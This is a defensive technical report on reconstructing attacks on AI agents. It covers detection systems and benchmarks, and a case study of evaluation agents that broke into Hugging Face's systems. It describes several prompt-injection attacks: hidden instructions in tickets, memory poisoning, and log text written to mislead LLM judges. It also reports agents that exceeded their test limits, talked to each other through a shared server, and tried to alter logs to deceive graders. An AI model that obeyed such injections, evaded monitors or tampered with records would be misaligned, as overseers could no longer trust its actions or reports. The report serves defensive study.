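AScope sends the highest-scoring paths to a language model that acts as a supervisor, so a slow attack with a low score may never get a review. The supervisor applies three policies:

- Intent consistency: AScope uses the user's request and the agent's declared plan to write a list of permitted goals, resources and limits, once per session. A path violates the policy if its actions depart from that list.
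- Data-flow confidentiality: a path violates the policy if sensitive data goes to an untrusted destination. An item counts as sensitive if *s*(*y*) is at least 0.7.
- Control-flow integrity: a model estimates how much privilege each node has. A path violates the policy if a node with less privilege takes control of one with more, without authorisation.

The paper defines the confidentiality test as *S* ∩ *O* ≠ ∅, where *S* is the set of sensitive items on the path and *O* is the set of untrusted destinations. Taken literally, this requires a password or key to also be a network address. The intended test is presumably whether the path carries an item in *S* to a destination in *O*. Contact details have a base risk of only 0.68, which does not meet the threshold for *S*, so a stolen list of customers' addresses counts as sensitive only if some warning sign raises the score.

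The support-ticket path would fail the first check because the employee asked only for a summary. It would fail the second if the storage bucket is not on the trusted list. The first check is less reliable if the agent writes its plan after reading the ticket, since the hidden instruction could then be part of the plan.

The supervisor returns a yes-or-no decision and a short reason that cites details such as a file path or destination. An analyst can compare these details with the records.

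### AScope's ten scenarios

Cai and colleagues built ten attack scenarios in five applications and marked the true attack paths and nodes by hand.

| | In the answer key | Found | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 23 | 13 | 3 | 81.3% | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| Nodes | 72 | 55 | 2 | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |

AScope found every path in only one of the ten scenarios, partly because of how paths are scored. It sometimes merges paths that meet at a shared node, and a merged path doesn't count as a match for each original, though an analyst might still find it useful. The results for individual scenarios add up to four false paths instead of three, which would lower the path F1 slightly, to 65.0%.

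The graph made the largest difference. Without it, the same supervisor and policies had a node F1 of 21.9%, compared with 62.0% without the extraction of sensitive items and 78.3% without the final review. A language model evidently does much worse with raw logs than with events already joined into paths.

AScope took 52 to 197 seconds per scenario of about 2,000 log entries, depending on the language model. Building the graph took less than 0.02 seconds. Even at the fastest rate, a company with 10,000 sessions of this size a day would need about 144 hours of processing for each day's sessions, or about six reviews running at all times. It would make more sense to use AScope on sessions that have already triggered an alert.

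Ten scenarios are too few to give a reliable detection rate. If the 23 paths were independent, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 37% to 74%, but paths from the same scenario are not independent. The researchers designed the attacks, the answer key and the detector, although they set the parameters on separate data. Every scenario contained an attack, so the test can't measure how often AScope would build an attack path from a harmless session.

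### Tracing single arguments with Agent-Sentry

AScope's graph extends down to processes and files but doesn't connect a particular phrase in the ticket to a particular part of a command. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a graph that makes such connections for tool calls. They designed it to block injected actions as they happen, but an investigator could use the same records afterward.

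For each argument of a tool call, Agent-Sentry records its name, its value, its sources and whether the model copied, derived or generated it. Each source becomes an edge into the call, labelled with the argument's name. For example, an edge labelled "command" could run from the support ticket to the shell call. This edge is much more specific than a record that the ticket was somewhere in the prompt.

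However, the agent's own model reports the sources, and it may be following the attacker's instructions when it does. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these reports are not always reliable. Agent-Sentry therefore checks whether a value supposedly copied from a trusted source appears there, and searches earlier untrusted results for the same value. These checks work for copied text but less well for values the model has reworded or calculated.

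An injected action's arguments can all come from trusted sources, although the researchers also claim that at least one always comes from an untrusted source. For example, a hidden instruction to delete the newest backup could lead the agent to get the backup's identifier from a trusted tool, so the call would contain no untrusted value.

Agent-Sentry first applies a classifier to the graph to decide whether to allow a call. It checks unclear cases against a list of argument values from earlier harmless runs, and a language model judges the rest. On the researchers' own collection of 5,380 sessions, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless sessions, and the language model decided only 3.1% of actions.

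On agent tasks from two older collections not used in its training, the system blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless sessions. A version with hand-written detectors did better, blocking 95.0% of attacks and allowing 79.1% of harmless sessions. The paper's abstract gives 94.3% and 95.1% for these collections, but those figures come from a comparison that fitted and tested the system on the same sessions. The lower figures are a better guide to how it would perform in a new company.

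### Backward tracing by language models in Minos

Minos uses language models to choose which branches of a large graph to follow. It works on ordinary intrusions and has no nodes for prompts, but the same approach could help once an agent's attack has moved into the operating system. It repeats four steps:

1. A planning model proposes what the attacker probably did just before the known events, and says which records to look for.
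2. A second model turns this into a database query and first counts the matches. If there are more than 50, the planner has to narrow the search.
3. One model argues that each event is malicious, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides.
4. A memory model adds the confirmed events to a running account of the attack and its stages.

Minos stops when it identifies what appears to be the attacker's entry point, after 20 consecutive rounds that add nothing, or after 75 rounds in total. Counting a query's matches before reading them makes it possible to narrow the query instead of reading thousands of events around a busy process, but the narrower query can exclude an event that matters.

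Minos had an average recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.64 on 14 attack scenarios from public datasets. The average answer key had 24 edges and Minos returned 35, so an analyst would have to remove roughly a dozen false edges. DepImpact, an older method without language models, returned 68 edges with a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.24. A single language model with the same tools had a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.15. Without the opposing arguments, Minos's precision fell to 0.51.

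Minos took about 21 minutes per attack on average, compared with seconds for the older methods. This is acceptable for an investigation that would otherwise take a person hours.

The test made Minos's task easier by starting each trace from the last malicious event in the answer key, whereas a real investigation may begin from a false alarm. In one scenario, Minos stopped too early because it misidentified the stage of the attack, and its recall was 0.75. A trace of an attack on an agent could easily stop too early as well, because it might look complete when it reaches the process running the agent, even though the cause is a ticket that no operating-system record contains.

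### Models that misread logs

A model that reconstructs attacks can write a convincing account that treats routine activity as part of the attack. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined published reports from OCR-APT, an earlier system that uses a language model to write up suspicious events. The reports described `vmstat` and `lsof`, two standard monitoring programs, as signs of reconnaissance, and linked a routine package backup to privilege escalation and persistence. On one dataset, the final report placed only 3 of 16 known signs of the attack in the correct stage.

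The researchers' own system, ANCHOR, compares events with records of what is normal on the same computers, and in their tests these baselines improved the accounts more than any other part of the system. Investigators of AI agents need the same kind of comparison. A model with no record of the company's nightly backups might well describe one as a theft.

ANCHOR's design assumes that nobody manipulates the language model. This assumption is hard to defend for agent logs, since the support ticket's hidden instruction is in the records the model has to read. Attackers can also put text in web addresses, attempted usernames and DNS queries, which companies normally log.

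In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how well text added to malicious log entries could make them look harmless to GPT-4o mini. The model read synthetic security logs and classified events, wrote summaries or recommended a response. Each test used 120 of the altered entries. A plain order to ignore previous instructions never changed a classification, but false claims of authority and imitations of the log's own structure were much more effective.

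| Safeguard | Average success of all attacks | False authority, when classifying | Imitated log structure, when summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Marking and removal of suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Marking and a fixed set of answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

The averages improve with each safeguard, but individual attacks don't follow the same order. The summaries are particularly worrying for anyone reconstructing an attack, because a successful injection usually made the model omit the attack or play it down. The model seldom said explicitly that the entry was benign, so a check for such statements would have missed nearly all of these cases. Pandey and Bhujang tested only one small model, and newer ones may be more or less vulnerable.

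A second approach is to screen the logs before the model reads them. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that uses extra model calls to check a model's input and output. The share of hostile entries caught rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

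The result probably overstates the protection against the attacks in the table. All 200 hostile entries were based on requests from three jailbreak collections, and only ten used a false system label. A calmly worded note claiming that an administrator has approved an export would be a different and perhaps harder test.

Koutidis and colleagues also limited what a misled model could do by making it choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or stopping a process, instead of writing commands. Ordinary software checks the arguments. In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, all of which required human approval. One proposal to stop a process named the wrong target, which the argument check would have rejected. Another four blocked an attacker's address when the planned response was to disable a user account, so restricting the model to a list doesn't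 ensure that it has understood the attack.

Similarly, a model used for reconstruction should be allowed to propose links but not to delete records or close a case. It should cite the record behind each proposed link, and ordinary software should check that the record exists and that the identifiers match. An analyst can then review the model's path alongside one built without the model.

### Grading each link

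A finished attack path usually contains links of very different quality. Analysts can keep them apart by grading each link as observed, inferred or assumed:

- Observed: one record contains both ends of the link, or two records share an identifier that belongs only to this event. The agent had no way to alter those records.
- Inferred: no record contains the link, but the evidence fits it much better than the most plausible alternative. The analyst writes down that alternative.
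- Assumed: the only support is timing, or the need to fill a gap in the story.

Before settling on a grade, the analyst should check:

1. Which component wrote each record, and could the agent or the attacker have changed it?
2. Does the link show that one event caused the other, or only that it came first?
3. What harmless explanation would produce the same records?
4. Did a language model propose the link? If so, do the records it cited support it without the model's explanation?
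5. Which missing record would change the grade, and does anybody still have it?

Suppose the support agent's software logged the process number of each shell call, and only the agent's container had the credential. The grades would then be:

| Link | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket entered the prompt | Observed | The prompt log contains its full text |
| The ticket led to the shell call | Inferred | The bucket's name is in the command and in no other part of the prompt |
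| The shell call started the process | Observed | The tool-call record contains the process number |
| The process read the credential | Observed | A kernel event contains the process and the file |
| The process used the credential for the lookup and the export | Inferred | The cloud log has the same credential, and no other container had it |
| The answer to the lookup guided the export | Assumed | The lookup came first |
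| The DNS query was part of the attack | Assumed | It came one second after the export |

The path from the ticket to the export depends on two inferred links. If each is 90% likely to be right and they are independent, the whole path is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% likely to be right. A successful rerun without the ticket would strengthen the first link, and a record of the process's connection to the cloud provider would strengthen the second. The path doesn't depend on either assumed link, so uncertainty about the lookup's purpose and the DNS query doesn't weaken the conclusion that the ticket led to the theft.

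## Attacks spread over several sessions, agents or organisations

In the support-ticket attack, the ticket and the export belong to one session, so tracing back from the export leads to the ticket. Suppose instead that the hidden instruction tells the agent to save a note in its long-term memory saying that whenever someone asks for a customer report, it should send a copy to a certain storage bucket. The agent saves the note and writes an ordinary summary, and the session ends. Three weeks later, another employee asks for a customer report, and the agent sends a copy to the bucket.

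The second session has a new trace identifier, a new container and possibly a new credential, so investigators can't use these to link it to the first. The odd ticket appears only in the first session, and the theft only in the second, which contains no hostile text from outside. A backward trace from the export stops at a memory entry, and a path score that decays with time would give the ticket almost no weight.

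The agent's software can preserve the link by recording an identifier for each memory entry, along with the session and tool call that wrote it, and recording the same identifier each time the entry is read. The analyst can then follow the path from the ticket to the first session, the memory entry, the second session and the export. The analyst can also trace forward from the entry to every other session that read it. If the agent loads its whole memory at the start of each session, this trace will return every session for three weeks, so the analyst still needs evidence such as the bucket's name to find the ones that acted on the note.

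*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) points out that content can pass between sessions through a database row, a shared file, a job queue or an environment variable as well as through long-term memory, often with no record of the prompt that produced it. In one of the paper's examples, "semantic laundering", an agent reads a secret from a configuration file, a later session summarises it in neutral prose for a weekly digest, and a third session sends the digest outside the company. A search for the secret's exact text may find nothing after the second step. A list of the items in the prompt when the agent wrote the digest would still link the digest to the secret.

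An attacker can also divide the steps among agents. For example, one agent lists files, another reads one of them and a third sends a report. A trace identifier can join their records if the agents call each other, but no identifier is passed between agents that the attacker approaches separately. A rule that flags a read of sensitive data followed by an outgoing message would also miss the attack, because no single session contains both.

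### CSTM-Bench

CSTM-Bench, which Azarafrooz published in April 2026, tests whether a language model can find such attacks by reading messages from many sessions. It has 26 attack scenarios, each of a different type, and 28 harmless ones. Every scenario involves one of seven kinds of agent, such as customer-support or deployment agents, and each kind has a short policy on what it may do. A scenario counts as an attack only if it breaks that policy.

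An attack scenario has about 24 sessions on average, and about four messages in it contain part of the attack. In one example, someone gives a deployment agent six requests in six sessions:

1. Say which data sources are accessible.
2. Describe the configuration files.
3. Read the database configuration.
4. Summarise it for internal documentation.
5. Encode the summary for a backup.
6. Send the encoded text to an outside address for "monitoring".

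Half of the harmless scenarios are ordinary work. The other 14 are structured like attacks but stay within the policy. Some have a long run of routine approvals followed by another approval request, and others split an instruction between two agents.

Azarafrooz compared three judges, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The per-session judge reads one session at a time and flags the scenario if any session breaks the policy. The whole-log judge reads every message from every session in a single call. The short-list judge reads at most 50 entries, which a separate program selects by how surprising the messages are.

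The judges reviewed two versions of the attacks. For the second, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the sessions that the per-session judge had flagged. It had up to six attempts per session to make the requests look like authorised work without changing details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions, which left 12 attack scenarios in which the per-session judge flagged nothing. The paper also gives this number as 14, but its results support 12.

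| Judge | Original attacks caught, out of 26 | Rewritten attacks caught, out of 26 | False alarms on ordinary work, out of 14 | False alarms on attack-like work, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Whole-log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Short-list | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The per-session judge caught every original attack, so all of them were detectable within a single session. Reading the whole log reduced false alarms but missed three attacks. One was a "mosaic" attack, in which many harmless questions together reveal something confidential, such as the layout of a company's network. Reading several sessions together ought to help detect this kind of attack.

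On the rewritten attacks, the whole-log judge caught five of the 12 that the per-session judge no longer detected, but missed six that the per-session judge still caught. In each of those six, at least one session still broke the policy, and the whole-log judge apparently gave it too little weight among many sessions that looked authorised. Running both judges would catch 19 attacks but raise at least nine false alarms on the 14 attack-like scenarios.

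Three of the attack types work through stored memory or documents: implanting a false memory, sending commands through memory, and poisoning what the agent retrieves. After the rewriting, the per-session judge caught only the first of these, the whole-log judge caught only the second, and the short-list judge caught all three. The judges read only the incoming messages, not records of memory reads and writes. A company that logs entry identifiers would have a link that rewording can't hide, but CSTM-Bench doesn't measure how much this would help.

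The advantage of the short list is uncertain. With 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on the rewritten version is about 54% to 86%, and the interval for the whole log is 32% to 68%. The two judges disagreed on eight attacks, and the short-list judge was right on seven of them. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The data is synthetic, the judges all use the same model, and Azarafrooz did not tune the judges' prompts.

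It's also unclear why the short list helped. The attack scenarios have only 22 to 40 messages each, so a list of 50 entries could hold all of them. The benefit may come from merging similar messages, from the ranked order, or from the different instructions that the short-list judge received.

### When the log outgrows the context window

A model's context window is the most text it can read in one call. The largest log in CSTM-Bench took up 14.8% of a one-million-token window, so the whole-log judge could read every log in full. It missed attacks because their parts were scattered among harmless messages.

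Azarafrooz argues that longer logs would make things worse, because an operator would probably drop the oldest messages first, and those contain the start of a slow attack. The experiment doesn't test this, but its token counts make it plausible. The whole-log prompts contained about 2.77 million tokens for about 1,100 sessions, or 2,500 per session. At that rate, a window of one million tokens holds about 400 sessions. A company with 10,000 sessions a day would fill that window in about an hour, so the ticket from three weeks ago would already have been dropped. Including tool results would fill the window sooner.

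Another problem is that if a judge rereads the whole log after every session, the total it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of sessions. A short list has a fixed maximum length, which limits how much the judge reads at each check. But the program that maintains the list may discard the one message that mattered. In one rewritten attack, someone kept switching identities between sessions. The whole-log judge caught it, but the short-list judge missed it, probably because the softer wording made the key messages less surprising.

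An attacker can also write messages intended to influence the judge. CSTM-Bench includes messages that are harmless individually but form an instruction to the judge when software joins them into one log. Some attacks end with an extra session in which the attacker claims that everything before it was an authorised drill and asks the judge to withdraw the alert. A judge that complies gets no credit for detecting the attack. This rule is right because the claim arrives through the same channel as the attack and the judge can't verify it. Evidence of authorisation has to come from a system that the attacker can't write to.

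### Intentions before action, or logs afterward

Azarafrooz believes that defenders should correlate prompts before the agent acts rather than logs afterward. A request to summarise a configuration file and post the summary to an outside address is already a plan to steal data, and a SIEM search finds the transfer only after the data has left.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument. Let *G* be the attacker's goal, *P* the prompts, *E* what the agent and its tools do, and *L* the resulting logs. If each depends only on the one before it, they form a chain

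*G* → *P* → *E* → *L*,

and a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(*G*; *P*) ≥ I(*G*; *E*) ≥ I(*G*; *L*),

where I(*X*; *Y*) is the amount of information that *X* and *Y* provide about each other. The logs can't contain more information about the attacker's goal than the prompts do.

The theorem is correct, but an investigator mostly wants to know about *E*. A prompt asking the agent to send a file is the same whether the agent refused, the network blocked the transfer or the file went out. Only later records can distinguish these outcomes, and the inequality doesn't show that prompts are better evidence of what ran than logs are.

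The chain also assumes that the attacker's influence always passes through the prompts. The tampered MCP package is a counterexample, because the logs contain details of its theft that appear in no prompt.

A detector may miss information that is in the log. The short list is made from the whole log, so by the same theorem it can't contain more information about the attacker's goal than the log does. Yet the judge given the short list caught six more of the rewritten attacks than the judge given the whole log. The rewriting also shows that an attacker can easily disguise a stated intention. The model that rewrote the sessions presented theft as a scheduled test, but it had to keep the addresses, paths and tool names, which would reappear in tool-call and network logs.

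The results also do not show that reading prompts gives an earlier warning, because the whole-log judge gave its verdict after all the messages had arrived. The scoring then counted a correct verdict as detecting every part of the attack, including the parts before the harm. A defender who wants to prevent a theft has to check requests before they run, but needs the logs to find out whether the check worked.

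### Linking sessions by tool calls and writing style

A company may also want to know whether several attacks on different agents came from one attacker. Park, Choi and colleagues, in the workshop paper *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (July 2026), study agents that share no memory or messages. In their example, a coding agent reads a code review that contains an instruction to steal a private key. Minutes later, reworded versions of the instruction reach a support agent and a data-analysis agent that belong to other teams. Each agent's defence handles its own incident, but all three agents send their traffic through one gateway, where software can compare the sessions.

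The method describes each session with three groups of features:

- Structure: how often each tool call occurs, alone or in runs of two or three, with its success or failure. This group also includes which tool the agent tries after an error, and the broad type of activity.
- Timing: the number of calls, the gaps between them and the length of the session, along with the sizes of the data.
- Writing style: how often each sequence of three to five characters or bytes occurs in the prompt.

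For two sessions *s* and *s*′, the similarity score is

*K*(*s*, *s*′) = Σ *w*ᵢ cos(*f*ᵢ(*s*), *f*ᵢ(*s*′)),

where *f*ᵢ is the list of numbers for group *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers chose the weights by trying combinations on labelled sessions, in steps of 0.1. The best combination was 0.6 for structure, 0.4 for style and 0 for timing, so timing has no effect on the final score. They suggest that it might still be useful with more detailed records.

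Suppose two sessions have a structural similarity of 0.9 and a style similarity of 0.3. Their score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the attacker rewords one prompt and the style similarity falls to 0.1, the score falls only to 0.58, because the tool calls are still alike.

Park and colleagues tested the method on a dataset they built of 70% harmless traffic, 15% isolated attacks and 15% campaigns of several sessions. Simulated attackers with different habits produced the attacks. The method separated pairs of sessions in the same campaign from unrelated pairs with an AUROC of 0.82. Single-session detectors that the researchers adapted to this task did little better than guessing, which isn't surprising because they were designed for a different task.

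An AUROC of 0.82 still leaves many errors, because *n* sessions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With 10,000 sessions a day, there are about 50 million pairs, and a false-link rate of 1% would produce about 500,000 false links. If the company compares only 200 sessions that have already raised an alert, the same rate would produce about 199 false links among 19,900 pairs. The researchers intend the method as a second stage after ordinary detection, which seems the only practical way to use it.

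The researchers' controls showed that the score depends partly on writing style, so two employees who use the same template could look like one attacker. The software meant to group sessions in deployment needs at least three to form a group, so it can't identify a campaign of only two sessions. Some signal remained when simulated attackers reworded prompts, added delays or reordered tool calls, even when they knew which features the method used. The researchers did not test attackers who could also see the scores and adjust to them.

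A high score is therefore a reason to look for a shared address, credential or unusual string. An analyst who finds none should grade the link as assumed.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software vulnerabilities, and the agents were trying to get the solutions to their tasks. Although the agents were the attackers rather than the targets, the intrusion is a good case for studying reconstruction because the evidence was split between two companies that at first investigated separately.

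Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security telemetry.

Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July gives a less favourable account, according to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several layers of security software, including the SIEM, had produced signals, but nothing combined them while the attack was running, and the alerts were not rated as severe as they should have been.

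Both accounts could be true if the correlation happened too late or produced an alert that nobody treated as urgent. The disclosure fits this explanation, because the agents moved through internal systems over a weekend and Hugging Face afterward changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Recovering 17,600 actions

The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions came from the agent's logs on a code sandbox it had used. The investigators matched them to shell commands and evaluation submissions, and then to Hugging Face's own logs from its data-processing machines and API. The reconstruction therefore depended heavily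 on records the attacker had left behind, in addition to the victim's own logs.

A cluster contains 2.8 actions on average, so reading one entry per cluster cuts the number of entries by almost two-thirds. The number of actions also varied widely from day to day. According to noze, there were 7,677 on 11 July, or 44% of the total, compared with 1,135 the day before.

An investigator who counted requests without checking their outcomes would have greatly overestimated the damage. Most of the agent's actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told the magazine that the agent had made all its destructive cloud calls in a mode that only simulates the action.

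Some evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search found only 25% of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the key. Hugging Face used network records to rule out bulk copying of an internal database that the agents had read.

Hugging Face used language-model agents to rebuild the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real effects from decoys. It says this took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to process the logs because they contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face's account is detailed, but it comes from the victim, and no independent forensic investigation had confirmed it when noze wrote its summary.

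### What OpenAI's records added

Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but on 16 July it did not know which model they ran on. OpenAI had the evaluation tasks, the models' written reasoning and the test environment's logs.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and says that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. It offers a motive: 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

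The agents held these discussions on a server that OpenAI had provided for downloading software packages. Agents in separate runs left notes there that later agents found, so the server became an unplanned shared memory. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found and reused material that earlier agents had left there. An investigator with complete records of only that run would not have known where the material came from.

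OpenAI also found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. These attempts show why a company should store its records where an agent can't alter them.

### Warnings that went unlinked

OpenAI's report describes several warnings before the intrusion:

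- Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the shared notes and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

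Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the messages at the time of the July outage. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Each warning was easy to explain on its own, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. Snowflake's reviewers had the same difficulty with authorised security work. OpenAI needed to ask whether the agents had stayed within the limits of the test, and by late June it had evidence that some had not. All three warnings also involved the package server, so searching past incidents for that server might have connected them.

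### How the two companies found that they were investigating one event

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI's research environment. Nothing yet suggested that these calls were connected to Hugging Face.

The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the name of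 OpenAI's package server and the same outside account.

The shared credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because two attackers can steal the same credential. The server name and storage account also matched, which makes coincidence very unlikely. An investigator can search for all three identifiers without reading any prompts.

Companies could compare such identifiers before they know they are dealing with the same incident. For long random credentials, they could exchange hashes, which would reveal a match without revealing the credentials. The keyed hashes in a company's own logs wouldn't work for this, because the same credential has a different hash under each company's key.

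### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI ran the evaluations without the safeguards in its customer products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI claims that these safeguards would have flagged the activity:

- Its cybersecurity filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym outputs as unsafe.
- Auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested.

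It also claims that its current monitor of models' reasoning, which it expanded after the incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own testing after the fact, and OpenAI calls the auto-review experiments preliminary. It reports no false-alarm rates. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI doesn't say they tested the safeguards.

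The claim about the filters is the least informative. ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so a filter that flags its outputs would presumably also flag runs in which the agents stayed within the test. Auto-review is more relevant because it examines individual actions. The claim about the reasoning monitor is hard to assess because OpenAI knew by then what to look for, and the company says hindsight helped it find such behaviour in old runs. A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings first and then run it on a mixture of harmless runs and new kinds of misconduct.

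The alert of 27 June was correct, but the evaluation continued, so an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule addresses the June mistake more directly than a better detector would.

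## What current security products link

A responder with 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert needs the related records already in one place. Several companies sell products that do some of this linking. Microsoft publishes detailed documentation for Defender. Wiz and Datadog describe their products in company blog posts, and Sysdig in a product announcement, so claims about these three need more caution.

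### Prompt alerts in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender is a family of security products for computers, accounts, email and cloud services. Its prompt alerts depend on where an agent runs.

For applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the alerts often start with a prompt filter called Prompt Shields. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists one alert for jailbreak attempts that the filter blocked and another for attempts that it detected but let through because of the customer's settings or low confidence. Both have medium severity, so sorting by severity won't put the more urgent alerts, those for attempts that were let through, ahead of the others.

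Microsoft uses "jailbreak" here for direct prompt injection. The list links only one alert to indirect injection, and that alert is for instructions in invisible characters. It is therefore unclear whether any alert would cover a hidden instruction in ordinary words, such as the one in the support ticket. The list also includes alerts for later steps in an attack, such as a credential in a model's response or an unusual tool call. The tool-call alert has low severity.

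In February 2026, Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications and agents, had 12 agent alerts, all in preview and not yet ready for general release. They covered prompts, web addresses, and the origin and volume of requests, but not unusual tool calls.

Defender keeps a more useful record for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. It flags direct and indirect injection separately, and Microsoft says that when the injection came from a file in SharePoint, its file-sharing service, the record includes a reference to that file. An analyst can then trace the attack a short way forward by searching for other flagged sessions that involved the same file, without having to guess which document contained the instruction.

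For agents built with Copilot Studio, a platform for people who don't write code, Defender checks each tool call before it runs. If the call looks suspicious, Defender blocks it, tells the user and raises an alert. However, Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that without a separate connection to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks calls but no alerts or incidents appear in its portal. The security team could then miss a long series of attempted attacks.

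### One alert, from hidden text to incident

Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that fetches a project's documentation to answer a question. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to read a local `.env` file, which often contains passwords and keys, and post it to an outside address. Defender's protection for agents on employees' computers, which is in preview, handles this as follows:

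1. The agent's software passes the fetched page to Defender through a hook, which is a point where outside software can inspect and stop an agent's actions. There are hooks for the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response.
2. Defender scans the page and detects the hidden instruction.
3. In block mode, Defender stops the agent's next action and notifies the user. In audit mode, it lets the action continue.
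4. In either mode, Defender sends the security team an alert called "Suspicious AI prompt injection". The alert includes the process tree.
5. Defender groups the alert with related activity into an incident, which analysts investigate as one case.

The last step groups the prompt alert with other evidence. *Protect Copilot Studio AI Agents in Real Time with Microsoft Defender* (Cohen, 2025) describes the same kind of grouping for blocked calls in Copilot Studio. The grouping draws on evidence from email, employees' computers, identities, applications and cloud services, and the incident shows a timeline and the relationships between accounts and machines.

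Cohen claims that this builds the complete story of an attack, often before an analyst opens the case. This is a marketing claim, because an incident can contain only what a connected product has recorded. Microsoft's overview of these functions also doesn't give the rule for linking two signals. An analyst should therefore look for a shared process, credential or file behind each link, and treat a link without one as assumed.

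In the `.env` example, blocking keeps the file on the computer, so there is little else to link. The grouping matters more in audit mode, or when the scan misses the hidden text. A missed scan produces no prompt alert, so the incident has to start from something else, such as an alert on the outgoing connection. If Defender allows a shell command, the hooks don't show what it does while running, so the analyst also needs Defender's ordinary records of processes and files.

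In June 2026 this protection covered two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, and Microsoft listed OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex as "coming soon". Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), published on 17 November, announces an extension of the protection on Windows. It also announces a preview that extends Defender's security assessments to agents on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Google Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These assessments can find an agent with too many permissions, but they don't record what the agent did during an attack.

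### The links that depend on the customer

Many Azure applications call the model through one shared account, so an alert alone doesn't identify the user. Developers can add the user's identifier, the source address and the application's name to each call, and Microsoft then includes them in the alerts. All three fields are optional, and a call with a misspelled field name still succeeds. A typing error could therefore remove the link between alerts and users without anyone noticing until an investigation.

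The availability of prompt text also depends on settings. Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* describes a switch that adds suspicious segments of prompts and responses to alerts. These segments may be enough to judge the alert, but they omit the rest of the prompt. To keep the full text, a customer can store prompts and responses in Purview, Microsoft's product for managing company data, which requires its own licence.

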